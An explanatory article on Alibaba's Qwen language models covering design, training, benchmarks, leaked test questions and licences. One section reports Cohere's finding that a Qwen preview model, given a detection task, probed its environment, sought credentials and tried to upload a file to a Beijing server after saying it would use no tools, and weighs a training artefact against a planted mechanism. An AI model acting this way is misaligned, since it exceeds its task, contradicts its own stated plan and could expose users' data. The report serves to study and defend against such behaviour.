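# Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen), Alibaba's family of AI models

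## The Qwen models and how they are built

Qwen is a family of large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece. The Chinese internet company Alibaba has developed it since 2023 at its cloud division's Tongyi Lab in Hangzhou. The full name is Tongyi Qianwen (通义千问). Tongyi, Alibaba's brand for its AI models, means roughly "general meaning", and Qianwen means "a thousand questions". "Qwen" is short for Qianwen, which *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) translates as "thousands of prompts".

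A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its output. Model names usually include the parameter count. Qwen-7B has about 7 billion (B), and the largest recent models have trillions (T). Alibaba puts the weights of most Qwen models online. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines, and make derivative models by further training, compressing or merging them. The training data and code usually stay private, so the models are less open than ordinary open-source software. Alibaba has usually held back the largest model of a generation, which it labels Max, and sold access to it through its cloud.

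Alibaba opened a beta version of its Tongyi Qianwen chatbot in April 2023 and released the weights of Qwen-7B in August. It opened the chatbot to the public in September, after Chinese regulators cleared it. Alibaba also released a 14B model that month, followed by 72B and 1.8B models in December.

### Llama's design, Alibaba's training

People often describe the first Qwen models as "based on" Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. This could mean either that Alibaba copied Llama's architecture or that it took Llama's trained weights and trained them further.

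The Qwen Technical Report says the models adopt Llama's approach with modifications, such as extra learned constants in the attention layers that help with texts longer than those in training. Its list of modifications somewhat overstates how much Qwen differs from Llama, because it includes rotary positional embeddings, a way of encoding word order that Llama already had, as the report acknowledges. But Alibaba did the training itself. The team started from a vocabulary in OpenAI's public software and added Chinese characters and words, reaching about 152,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes and that providers bill by. It then trained the 1.8B, 7B and 14B models on 2.2, 2.4 and 3.0 trillion tokens respectively. Llama had no 1.8B or 14B version to start from, and nothing in the report describes loading Meta's weights into the 7B model.

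Alibaba released three more generations by April 2025. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the second generation, and the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describe the next two. In a model name such as 57B-A14B, the second number is the number of parameters used for each token.

| Generation | Release | Sizes | Training tokens | Languages | Main change |
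|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | August–December 2023 | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 2.2T–3.0T (up to 14B) | English, Chinese and others; no count | Llama-style design with Alibaba's own vocabulary and data |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B, 57B-A14B | 7T (0.5B model: 12T; 57B-A14B: a further 4.5T) | About 30 | Less memory per token; more code and mathematics |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B; closed Turbo and Plus | 18T | 29 | Better-filtered data; over 1 million examples of good answers |
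| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | 36T | 119, including dialects | Reasoning and quick answers in one model |

Qwen2 saves memory in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. For every earlier token, the model stores a "key", which it compares with the new token's "query" to determine how relevant the earlier token is, and a "value", which carries that token's content. In the first Qwen models, each of the parallel attention units, or heads, kept its own keys and values. In Qwen2-72B, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the memory needed to store them to an eighth.

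The training data grew twelvefold from the first Qwen-14B to Qwen3, but more text did not always produce a better model. When Yang and colleagues loosened their quality filter for Qwen2, the dataset grew from 7 to 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the larger set showed no significant improvement. They kept the smaller, more strictly filtered set for the bigger models.

As the training data grew, the team improved its filters and relied increasingly on text produced by earlier Qwen models. For Qwen2.5, it used Qwen2 models to grade candidate texts and sort them by subject, so that it could cut back on the e-commerce and social-media pages that are so common on the web. It also used Qwen2 models to generate synthetic material on mathematics, code and general knowledge. For Qwen3, the team used a Qwen2.5 vision model to extract text from PDF-like documents, and used Qwen2.5 and its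 mathematics and coding variants to generate textbooks, exercises and code. The extracted text and the synthetic text each amounted to trillions of tokens.

### QwQ and reasoning

Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Alibaba released a separate reasoning model called QwQ, short for "Qwen with Questions", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Alibaba released the weights of a preview version in November 2024, but not its data or training method. The finished model, QwQ-32B, followed in March 2025. The Qwen team's launch post outlined how it had used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

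The team started with a "cold-start" version of the model and first trained it on mathematics and coding problems. One program compared the model's final answers with known solutions, and another ran its code against tests. The score depended only on the result, not on how the model reached it. A shorter second round covered general abilities such as following instructions, using a reward model, which is a network that scores answers for quality, and some rule-based checks.

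The method suits mathematics and code, and transfers less easily to essays or advice, because it relies on simple checks that are hard to fool. QwQ also left users with one model to run for hard problems and another for everyday requests, until Qwen3 combined the two in a single model.

### How the team trained Qwen3

Alibaba built Qwen3 in the usual two phases. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant.

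Pre-training had three stages. The team first trained every model on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. It then used about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, with a larger share of science, engineering, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Finally, it used hundreds of billions of tokens, in sequences of 32,768, to lengthen the context window, the number of tokens a model can consider at once. Three quarters of those tokens came from texts longer than 16,384 tokens. Two techniques that need no further training then quadruple the window, to about 131,000 tokens in most of the models.

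The team also chose its mix of training data text by text, whereas earlier researchers had mostly weighted whole sources. It labelled over 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, and tested different mixes on small models before training the large ones.

Only the two strongest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through the full post-training, which had four stages.

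It began with a cold start. The team collected problems with checkable answers and removed those that Qwen2.5-72B could solve without writing out its reasoning. QwQ-32B then produced several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive, guessed or inconsistent, and trained the new model on a selection of the rest. It kept this stage short to establish a pattern of reasoning while leaving room for further improvement.

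The improvement came from reinforcement learning on just 3,995 problems. The team used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, which Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, set out compactly. The model writes a group of answers to one problem and receives a reward r for each. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

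and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no answer stands out and the problem teaches nothing. That helps explain why the team wanted problems that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach. After 170 training steps the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, had risen from 70.1 to 85.1.

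Next the team merged this reasoning ability, the thinking mode, with a non-thinking mode for quick replies by training the model on examples of both. A flag in the user's message marked which mode to use, and the non-thinking examples left the space for reasoning empty. If a conversation contained several flags, the model followed the last one. To preserve what the model had already learned, the team took the thinking examples from the model's own successful output.

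After the merger, the model could answer with full reasoning or with none. It could also answer from unfinished reasoning, although the team had not trained it to, and this made a thinking budget possible. The user sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches that limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. In the team's tests, larger budgets consistently gave better results.

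The last stage was broader reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools. Fixed rules scored some answers, Qwen2.5-72B graded others against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored responses to open-ended requests.

The team trained the six smaller models by distillation instead, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The small "student" first learned from answers that the larger "teachers" had written in both modes. Then the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. This second step, on-policy distillation, corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which seldom occur in a teacher's answers. It also gives feedback at every token, while the reinforcement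 learning described above gives one score for a whole answer. The team reports that distillation produced better results than the four-stage training in a tenth of the computing time.

### From Qwen3 to Qwen4

The releases then came faster. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, had over a trillion parameters and, according to Alibaba Cloud, was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026, Qwen3.6 in April and Qwen3.7-Max in May. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August (Alibaba, 2026) and published its weights on 12 August, the first time it had done so for a Max model. A 27B version and a smaller model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out later that month. Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, available only as a service.

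All the recent Max models for which Alibaba gives figures use a mixture of experts (MoE). A dense model, such as Qwen3-32B, uses all its parameters for every token. In an MoE model many small networks, the experts, take the place of the single large network that processes each token after attention. Yang and colleagues give the formula for Qwen2's version. For a token x, a router G assigns each expert Eᵢ a probability pᵢ, and the output is

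y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x)

with the sum running only over the few experts that have the highest probabilities. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token.

Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time, or 9.4%. This is more than the 6.3% that eight experts in 128 would give, because every token also uses shared parts such as attention. Qwen3.8-Max, which The Decoder describes as an extension of the Qwen3.5 design, uses 95 billion of 2.4 trillion, or 4.0%, and Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of 2.4 trillion, or 3.0%. Using fewer parameters at a time reduces the arithmetic, but all of them must still be held in memory because the next token may use different experts. At two bytes each, the parameters of Qwen3-235B-A22B fill 470 gigabytes. The Qwen team found that its Qwen3 MoE base models roughly matched dense ones while using a fifth as many active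 parameters.

Alibaba again reduced the active share of parameters in Qwen4-Max and redesigned much of the rest of the model. The fullest account is Park (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a Korean summary of the launch post. It describes changes to attention, the path between layers, and how the model represents short sequences of words.

Attention is the main obstacle to processing long texts. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, the computation grows with the square of the length, and a text of a million tokens needs about half a trillion comparisons per head in every layer. In Qwen4-Max, three layers in four avoid this with a method called Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token, so the computation per token stays constant. Because a fixed-size summary loses detail, every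 fourth layer still applies attention to the text itself, but selectively, through what Alibaba calls Qwen Sparse Attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a small "indexer" that divides the text into short blocks, estimates how much each matters to the current token, and passes only the most relevant ones to the full attention mechanism. Qwen3.8-Max already used the three-to-one ratio, and Qwen4 adds the selective layer.

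The second change is to the residual path, a running record that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Most models have one such path, but Qwen4-Max has four in parallel, with adjustable gates that control what each layer reads and writes. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) explains the benefit in terms of training, when corrections travel back through the layers along these paths. The paths also carry information forward when the model is in use.

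The third is a huge lookup table. At the second layer, the model takes the last few tokens, finds the entry for that combination and adds it to its representation of the text. This gives the model a ready-made description of common phrases and names with almost no extra computation. Deutscher compares the table to a cache of repeated calculations, but the comparison is a little loose because the entries are parameters learned in training. The table adds 328 billion parameters to the other 2.4 trillion, for a total of about 2.7 trillion.

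Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight preview of the Qwen4 design. SemiAnalysis notes that its headline size of 125B leaves out a 51B table, which brings the total to 176B. Outsiders can inspect the design in this smaller model. *Millie 2* (2026), a paper on running it on phones, describes 48 layers in twelve groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one sparse layer, as well as tables for pairs and triples of tokens.

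Alibaba's tests suggest that the new design more than made up for the lower active share. According to Park, the base model needs about 5 to 13% fewer bits than its predecessor to encode texts from four fields, which means it predicts them better. However, the tests are internal, and comparing two finished models cannot separate the effect of the design from that of different training data.

### What the reports leave out

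The training data is the largest gap in what Alibaba has disclosed about the models. Bai and colleagues list public web documents, encyclopedias, books and code. The Qwen3 team lists coding, science, reasoning tasks, books, multilingual text and synthetic data. Neither report identifies the websites or books, or gives the amount of text taken from each. Test questions or answers in the training data, known as contamination, inflate a model's scores. Bai and colleagues removed instruction examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with the tests they reported on, but nobody outside Alibaba can repeat that check without the data.

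A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. For the largest Qwen3 model, this gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The same estimate is impossible for Qwen4-Max, the newest model, because Alibaba has not published the number of training tokens. Alibaba did publish a curve of the model's training progress, but, as Park points out, the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100% instead of showing a token count.

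The gap also bears on a US accusation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

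Alibaba's reports cannot settle the matter. The Qwen3 report names only Alibaba's own models as teachers. Its on-policy method needs a teacher's probabilities for each next token, which Alibaba has for its own models but customers of closed American services generally do not get in full. Those customers do get finished answers, though, which are enough for the simpler kind of distillation. The Qwen3 report also dates from 2025, and by the time of the advisory Alibaba had released four more series, from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8.

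## Benchmark results and independent tests

Qwen4-Max is Alibaba's strongest model. In November 2026, outside tests put it well behind the best American models and slightly behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Alibaba's own results are mixed. According to company charts cited in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, just above the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Alibaba told reporters that the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it trails Kimi K3.1 by almost 19 points.

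According to Park's Korean summary of the launch post, Alibaba published results from 16 tests. Qwen4-Max came first on four, and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other twelve. Alibaba chose which tests to publish, so the count is more likely to overstate than understate the model's relative performance.

### Outside rankings

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the same nine tests on every model and combines the results in an index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. In one of the more heavily weighted tests, models make 132 changes to real software projects and are graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept each change. Another consists of 70 scientific research tasks. About 60% of the index is based on questions or answers that the test makers keep private, which makes it harder for a developer to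 train on them, deliberately or not.

Qwen4-Max scored 43 on this index, according to 一水 (2026) in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*. Its predecessor scored 34, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. The table compares both with some of their rivals, using the highest effort setting where a model has several.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
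| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 | November 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 | November 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (September version) | 34 | $10.03 | November 2026 |

A chart in TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026) shows a new top score of 65, held by a Claude 5.2 model, 22 points above Qwen4-Max. Among models with published weights, the best score in October was 32, shared by two models from outside the Qwen family.

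Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Qwen4-Max scored 43 on a newer, harder version than the one on which The Decoder reported a score of 56 for Qwen3.8-Max, so the lower score does not necessarily mean a worse result.

Qwen4-Max does better in rankings based on people's votes. Code Arena users compare web pages that two models built from the same request and vote for the better one. 一水 reports that Qwen4-Max came sixth in Code Arena's web development ranking with 1,750 points, directly behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. DesignArena, which also collects votes, placed it fourth for slide presentations and fifth for spreadsheets.

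In spreadsheets it gained 379 points over Qwen3.7-Max on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 379 this gives 0.90, so voters should prefer the new model's spreadsheet about nine times in ten. Votes are good evidence of how useful a page or a slide deck looks, but much weaker evidence of whether the code behind it is sound. They don't test physics or factual recall, which the Artificial Analysis index does.

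Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, ranked Qwen4-Max eleventh, with an accuracy of 63.2%. According to TecStudio, no Chinese model had placed higher in the Vals AI ranking.

### What a task costs

Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, both 25% less than for Qwen3.8-Max. The price of cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and stored, fell by 70% to $0.075. These are the international prices. TrustList's *Qwen4-Max* lists slightly lower input and output prices for the Beijing region, equivalent to $1.41 and $4.24.

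The output price is about a quarter of that for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than a tenth of that for GPT-6 Astra. But a low price per token does not guarantee a low total cost. Qwen3.8-Max cost more to run than Qwen3.7-Max, even though its token prices were lower. The Decoder reports that on a test of office tasks, it took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for the older model, and its input grew fifteenfold.

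The input grew much faster than the number of steps because the test sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 times that amount over n steps. That is 105 times the amount for 14 steps and 2,080 times for 64, or about twenty times as much text. The actual increase was a little smaller, but resending the conversation still makes long tasks expensive quickly.

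On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen4-Max cost an average of $3.27 per task, 67% less than its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max. 一水 points to shorter output, which fell from about 171,000 tokens per task to 105,000. However, 105,000 tokens at $4.50 per million cost only 47 cents, so input accounted for the other $2.80 or so. The same calculation for Qwen3.8-Max gives about $1.03 for output and $9 for input. More than nine tenths of the saving therefore came from input, where the lower price for cached text matters most.

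Qwen4-Max is therefore much better value than Qwen3.8-Max. It also costs about 11% less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores three points higher. But in October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher than Qwen4-Max at well under half the cost.

Alibaba's own evidence on cost comes from Work360, a test it built to imitate professional work. The test covers 26 fields divided into 721 specialities (杨, 2026, *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*). Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, against 47.74 for Qwen3.8-Max. It needed 24% or 35% fewer tokens to match the older model's performance, depending on the effort setting.

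The average cost of a Work360 task fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports a smaller cut in yuan, 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16. These figures imply exchange rates of 6.00 yuan to the dollar for the old model and 6.68 for the new one. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba's Chinese and international price lists differ, and that Qwen3.8-Max was already cheaper in China, so its price there had less room to fall.

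Without the tasks and the grading, people outside Alibaba cannot rerun Work360 or tell whether the tasks are typical of real work, whether the grading is fair, or whether the team tuned the model on similar tasks. The Artificial Analysis figures support the claim that costs fell steeply, since they show an even larger drop on tasks that Alibaba did not choose, but they do not verify the Work360 scores.

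### Earlier results and leaked test questions

In July 2024, Qwen2-72B ranked third on SuperCLUE, a benchmark for models' abilities in Chinese, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a strong result for a model that anyone could download, though a Chinese-language test favours a company with a lot of Chinese training data.

In April 2025 the Qwen3 team reported that Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.7 on AIME 2024, the school mathematics competition, and 81.5 on AIME 2025. These scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model had seen the answers to the 2024 problems, which had been online for more than a year when it came out. The 2025 problems had been online for only about two months. A model that had memorised the older problems would do worse on the newer ones, but the 2025 problems may also have been harder. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so the gap of 4.2 points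 amounts to little more than one problem.

Two experiments from 2025 examined the question more directly, using the previous generation of Qwen models. Both focused on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from a collection that has been public since 2021.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model by reinforcement learning but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse ones. In one version they assigned rewards at random, and in another they rewarded wrong answers.

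| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters as much improvement as correct ones. Because random rewards carry no information about mathematics, the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Training with random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families, such as Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

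Shao and colleagues suggest that the hidden ability was a habit of reasoning in computer code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out code in about 65% of its solutions, without running it, and these solutions were right more often than the others. After training with random rewards, the share rose above 90%. Telling the model to start with code also raised its score.

According to the researchers, random rewards can push the model in a particular direction because of clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which never restrains it because no probability can exceed 1. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers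 removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed instead that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the problems, although the missing text often contained information needed to solve them. On problems compiled after Qwen2.5's release, it completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

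This is hard to explain without contamination. Newer problems might be harder, but that does not explain why a model can recite one set of questions and not another. The result does not show that Alibaba put the test into the training data on purpose, since the problems appear on many websites and a team that collects trillions of tokens from the web would have to work hard to keep them out. It also does not show how many of the 500 problems the model could have solved without having seen them.

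To test whether random rewards work on problems that cannot have leaked into the training data, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. On these, only correct rewards gave steady improvement, which fits their view that the earlier gains came from memory. However, long calculations differ from competition mathematics and may give a model less room to improve by switching to a better style of reasoning. The experiment therefore weakens Shao and colleagues' explanation but does not rule it out.

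Later work has not ruled out either possibility. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. They also find that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but that this alone is not enough to improve the scores.

The leak matters most for older scores. Because of it, Qwen2.5's MATH-500 scores overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar problems, and a training method that raises them may have taught it nothing new. Neither experiment included Qwen3 or Qwen4, and Alibaba may have filtered its later training data better. Until Alibaba publishes that data, results on private or newly written questions deserve more weight than results on public ones. This is a reason to trust Artificial Analysis's score of 43 more than most of the scores in the launch post.

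### An attempted upload to Beijing

Benchmarks measure whether a model completes a task, but they can miss what else it does in the process. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open-weight preview of the Qwen4 design, had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Constantin (2026) describes the test in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

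Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark in which a model does the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test text and check that the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

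The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test environment off from the internet. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across all of Cohere's tests, but Cohere points out that a service handling 10 million calls a week could still have up to 100 cases in that time.

Cohere then looked for the trigger by giving the model the start of the command from the failed upload and having it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model used a network address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from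 0.5% to 23%. These rates are much higher than one in 100,000 because they measure how the model continues a suspicious command that Cohere had already started.

There are two main explanations. The behaviour could be an artefact of training, with the model reproducing fragments of recorded sessions it learned from, or someone could have trained it to contact Alibaba's servers. Cohere says it cannot tell which is right.

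The evidence fits a training artefact somewhat better than a deliberate mechanism. Alibaba's engineers would probably have recorded many sessions of models using tools on Alibaba's own cloud, where uploading a test file to a storage server is routine. The file contained no user data, and the behaviour disappeared when Cohere repeated the prompt. But a deliberate mechanism might also act rarely and begin by testing the connection. Alibaba could help clarify the cause by searching its training data for the Beijing server's address.

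Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells competing models and private installations. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues that companies are wrong to assume that running a model on their own servers keeps their data safe. Cohere's interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it does not make the warning wrong. Whatever the cause, on an ordinary laptop with internet access the request could have reached Beijing before anyone noticed. Blocking a model's outgoing connections, as Cohere did, prevents that.

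Alibaba reported new safety measures when it launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later. According to Stan, the company kept training data on defensive security work, such as finding and repairing software flaws, and removed data meant to make the model better at attacks. The separation can only be partial, because finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. Alibaba also added training to make the model less likely to help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both measures concern what a user might ask the model to do, but no user had asked for the upload that Cohere reported.

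## Licences, downloads and derivative models

Cohere could test Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on its own machines because Alibaba had published the weights. The licence determines what else a company may do with published weights, and Alibaba has used several licences since 2023. Most Qwen models now have one that lets anyone use them commercially for free. The restrictions apply mainly to the largest models.

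### The licences

Alibaba released Qwen-7B in August 2023 under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023). People could copy, change and redistribute the model for free, including for commercial use. A company needed Alibaba's permission only if its product had more than 100 million monthly active users. China Daily (2023) compared the release to Meta's Llama 2, released a month earlier. Llama 2's licence had a similar clause with a threshold of 700 million users.

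The Tongyi Qianwen licence also barred people from using the model or its output to improve any language model outside the Qwen family. A company could train Qwen further, for example, but could not distil it into a competing model by training Llama on Qwen's answers. US agencies accused Alibaba of much the same practice in 2026.

A stricter version followed in November. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) allows only non-commercial use, which it defines as research or evaluation, so even a charity offering the public a free chatbot would have needed separate permission.

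Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* kept the threshold of 100 million users but dropped the ban on improving other models. Instead, anyone who uses Qwen to train a model and distributes that model must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation.

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, has no user threshold and no rule about training other models. Users must pass on the licence text, keep existing notices and mark the files they change. They also receive a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, which ends if they sue someone for patent infringement over the model.

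| Generation | Under Apache 2.0 | Under other licences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | None | 7B, 14B, 72B: Tongyi Qianwen licence; 1.8B: research licence |
| Qwen2 (June 2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B | 72B: Tongyi Qianwen licence |
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 72B: Qwen licence; 3B: research licence |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | All eight models | None |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 (February–April 2026) | All open models | None |
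| Qwen3.8 (12–14 August 2026) | 27B | 2.4T-A95B: Qwen3.8-Max licence |

The licence for the 72B model included a user threshold in each of the first three generations. In September 2024 the Qwen team also put the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B under a research licence, though businesses could freely use the larger and stronger 7B, 14B and 32B models. The Qwen3 models, including the 235B model, had neither restriction.

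### How Alibaba opened and closed the Max models

The Next Web wrote of Qwen4-Max that "unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed". Among the earlier Max models, only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights. They were released in August 2026 as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first open Max-class model according to its model card. Alibaba sold Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max only as services. The word "flagship" may have caused the confusion, because Alibaba also used it in 2025 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, its largest open model at the time.

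Alibaba had become less open with its models in the months before the August release. The Qwen team's list of open releases includes a 397B model in February 2026, nothing above 35B in April and no Qwen3.7 models. The August release reversed that trend, but three months later Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. It has promised smaller open Qwen4 models.

The version of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba published in August reads only text and always reasons before it answers. The paid service also accepts images, can answer without reasoning and includes Alibaba's own tools. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the published version also lacks the service's context window of a million tokens. According to the model card, however, the difference is only in the default window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million.

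Closing Qwen4-Max does not take the earlier weights away from people who already have them. It also does not break any promise in the 2023 and 2024 licences, which both state that Alibaba has no obligation to develop further versions or license them to anyone.

### The $50 million clause

DeepLearning.AI's article compares the Qwen3.8-Max licence to the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba added two conditions. A company must credit the model if its use exceeds 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Certain businesses must also obtain a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.

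eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0...* (2026) names two kinds of business that this second condition covers, "model as a service" and "AI work assistant". Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) explains that the first means giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune the model while the provider keeps control of the inputs or parameters. Coding assistants are an example of the second.

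The clause requires a separate licence, and none of these accounts mentions an automatic share of revenue. Vercel, which offers the model to developers, also says that providers above the threshold need a commercial licence from Alibaba Cloud. The provider and Alibaba Cloud would have to negotiate a price, such as a share of revenue or a fixed fee.

It is less clear which revenue counts. eWeek and Forkast refer to a business's "aggregate revenue", which suggests everything it earns, while DeepLearning.AI's wording suggests only the revenue of the product built on Qwen. The difference doesn't matter for a start-up with a single product, but under the broader reading, a cloud company that earns billions would need a licence from the first day it offered Qwen, even as one model among hundreds.

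A small firm earning $5 million a year can modify Qwen3.8-Max, sell a coding assistant based on it and rent out access without a separate licence. Its main obstacle is hardware, since the weights take up 4.8 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The firm will probably rent the model from a host, whose price may include part of the host's own licence costs.

A large host that earns $500 million a year may use the model internally, but it needs the separate licence before it sells access to customers. On the broader reading of revenue, it must also credit the model because it takes in about $42 million a month. A host that earns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, would need the licence but would have to give credit only if it had over 100 million users.

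Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0, so the small firm and the large host may both do all of this without asking or paying Alibaba.

eWeek argues that the Max licence makes any truly successful company pay eventually. This goes too far, because the clause exempts internal use, certain single-purpose tools and tools that are not meant for work. A bank of any size could run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff.

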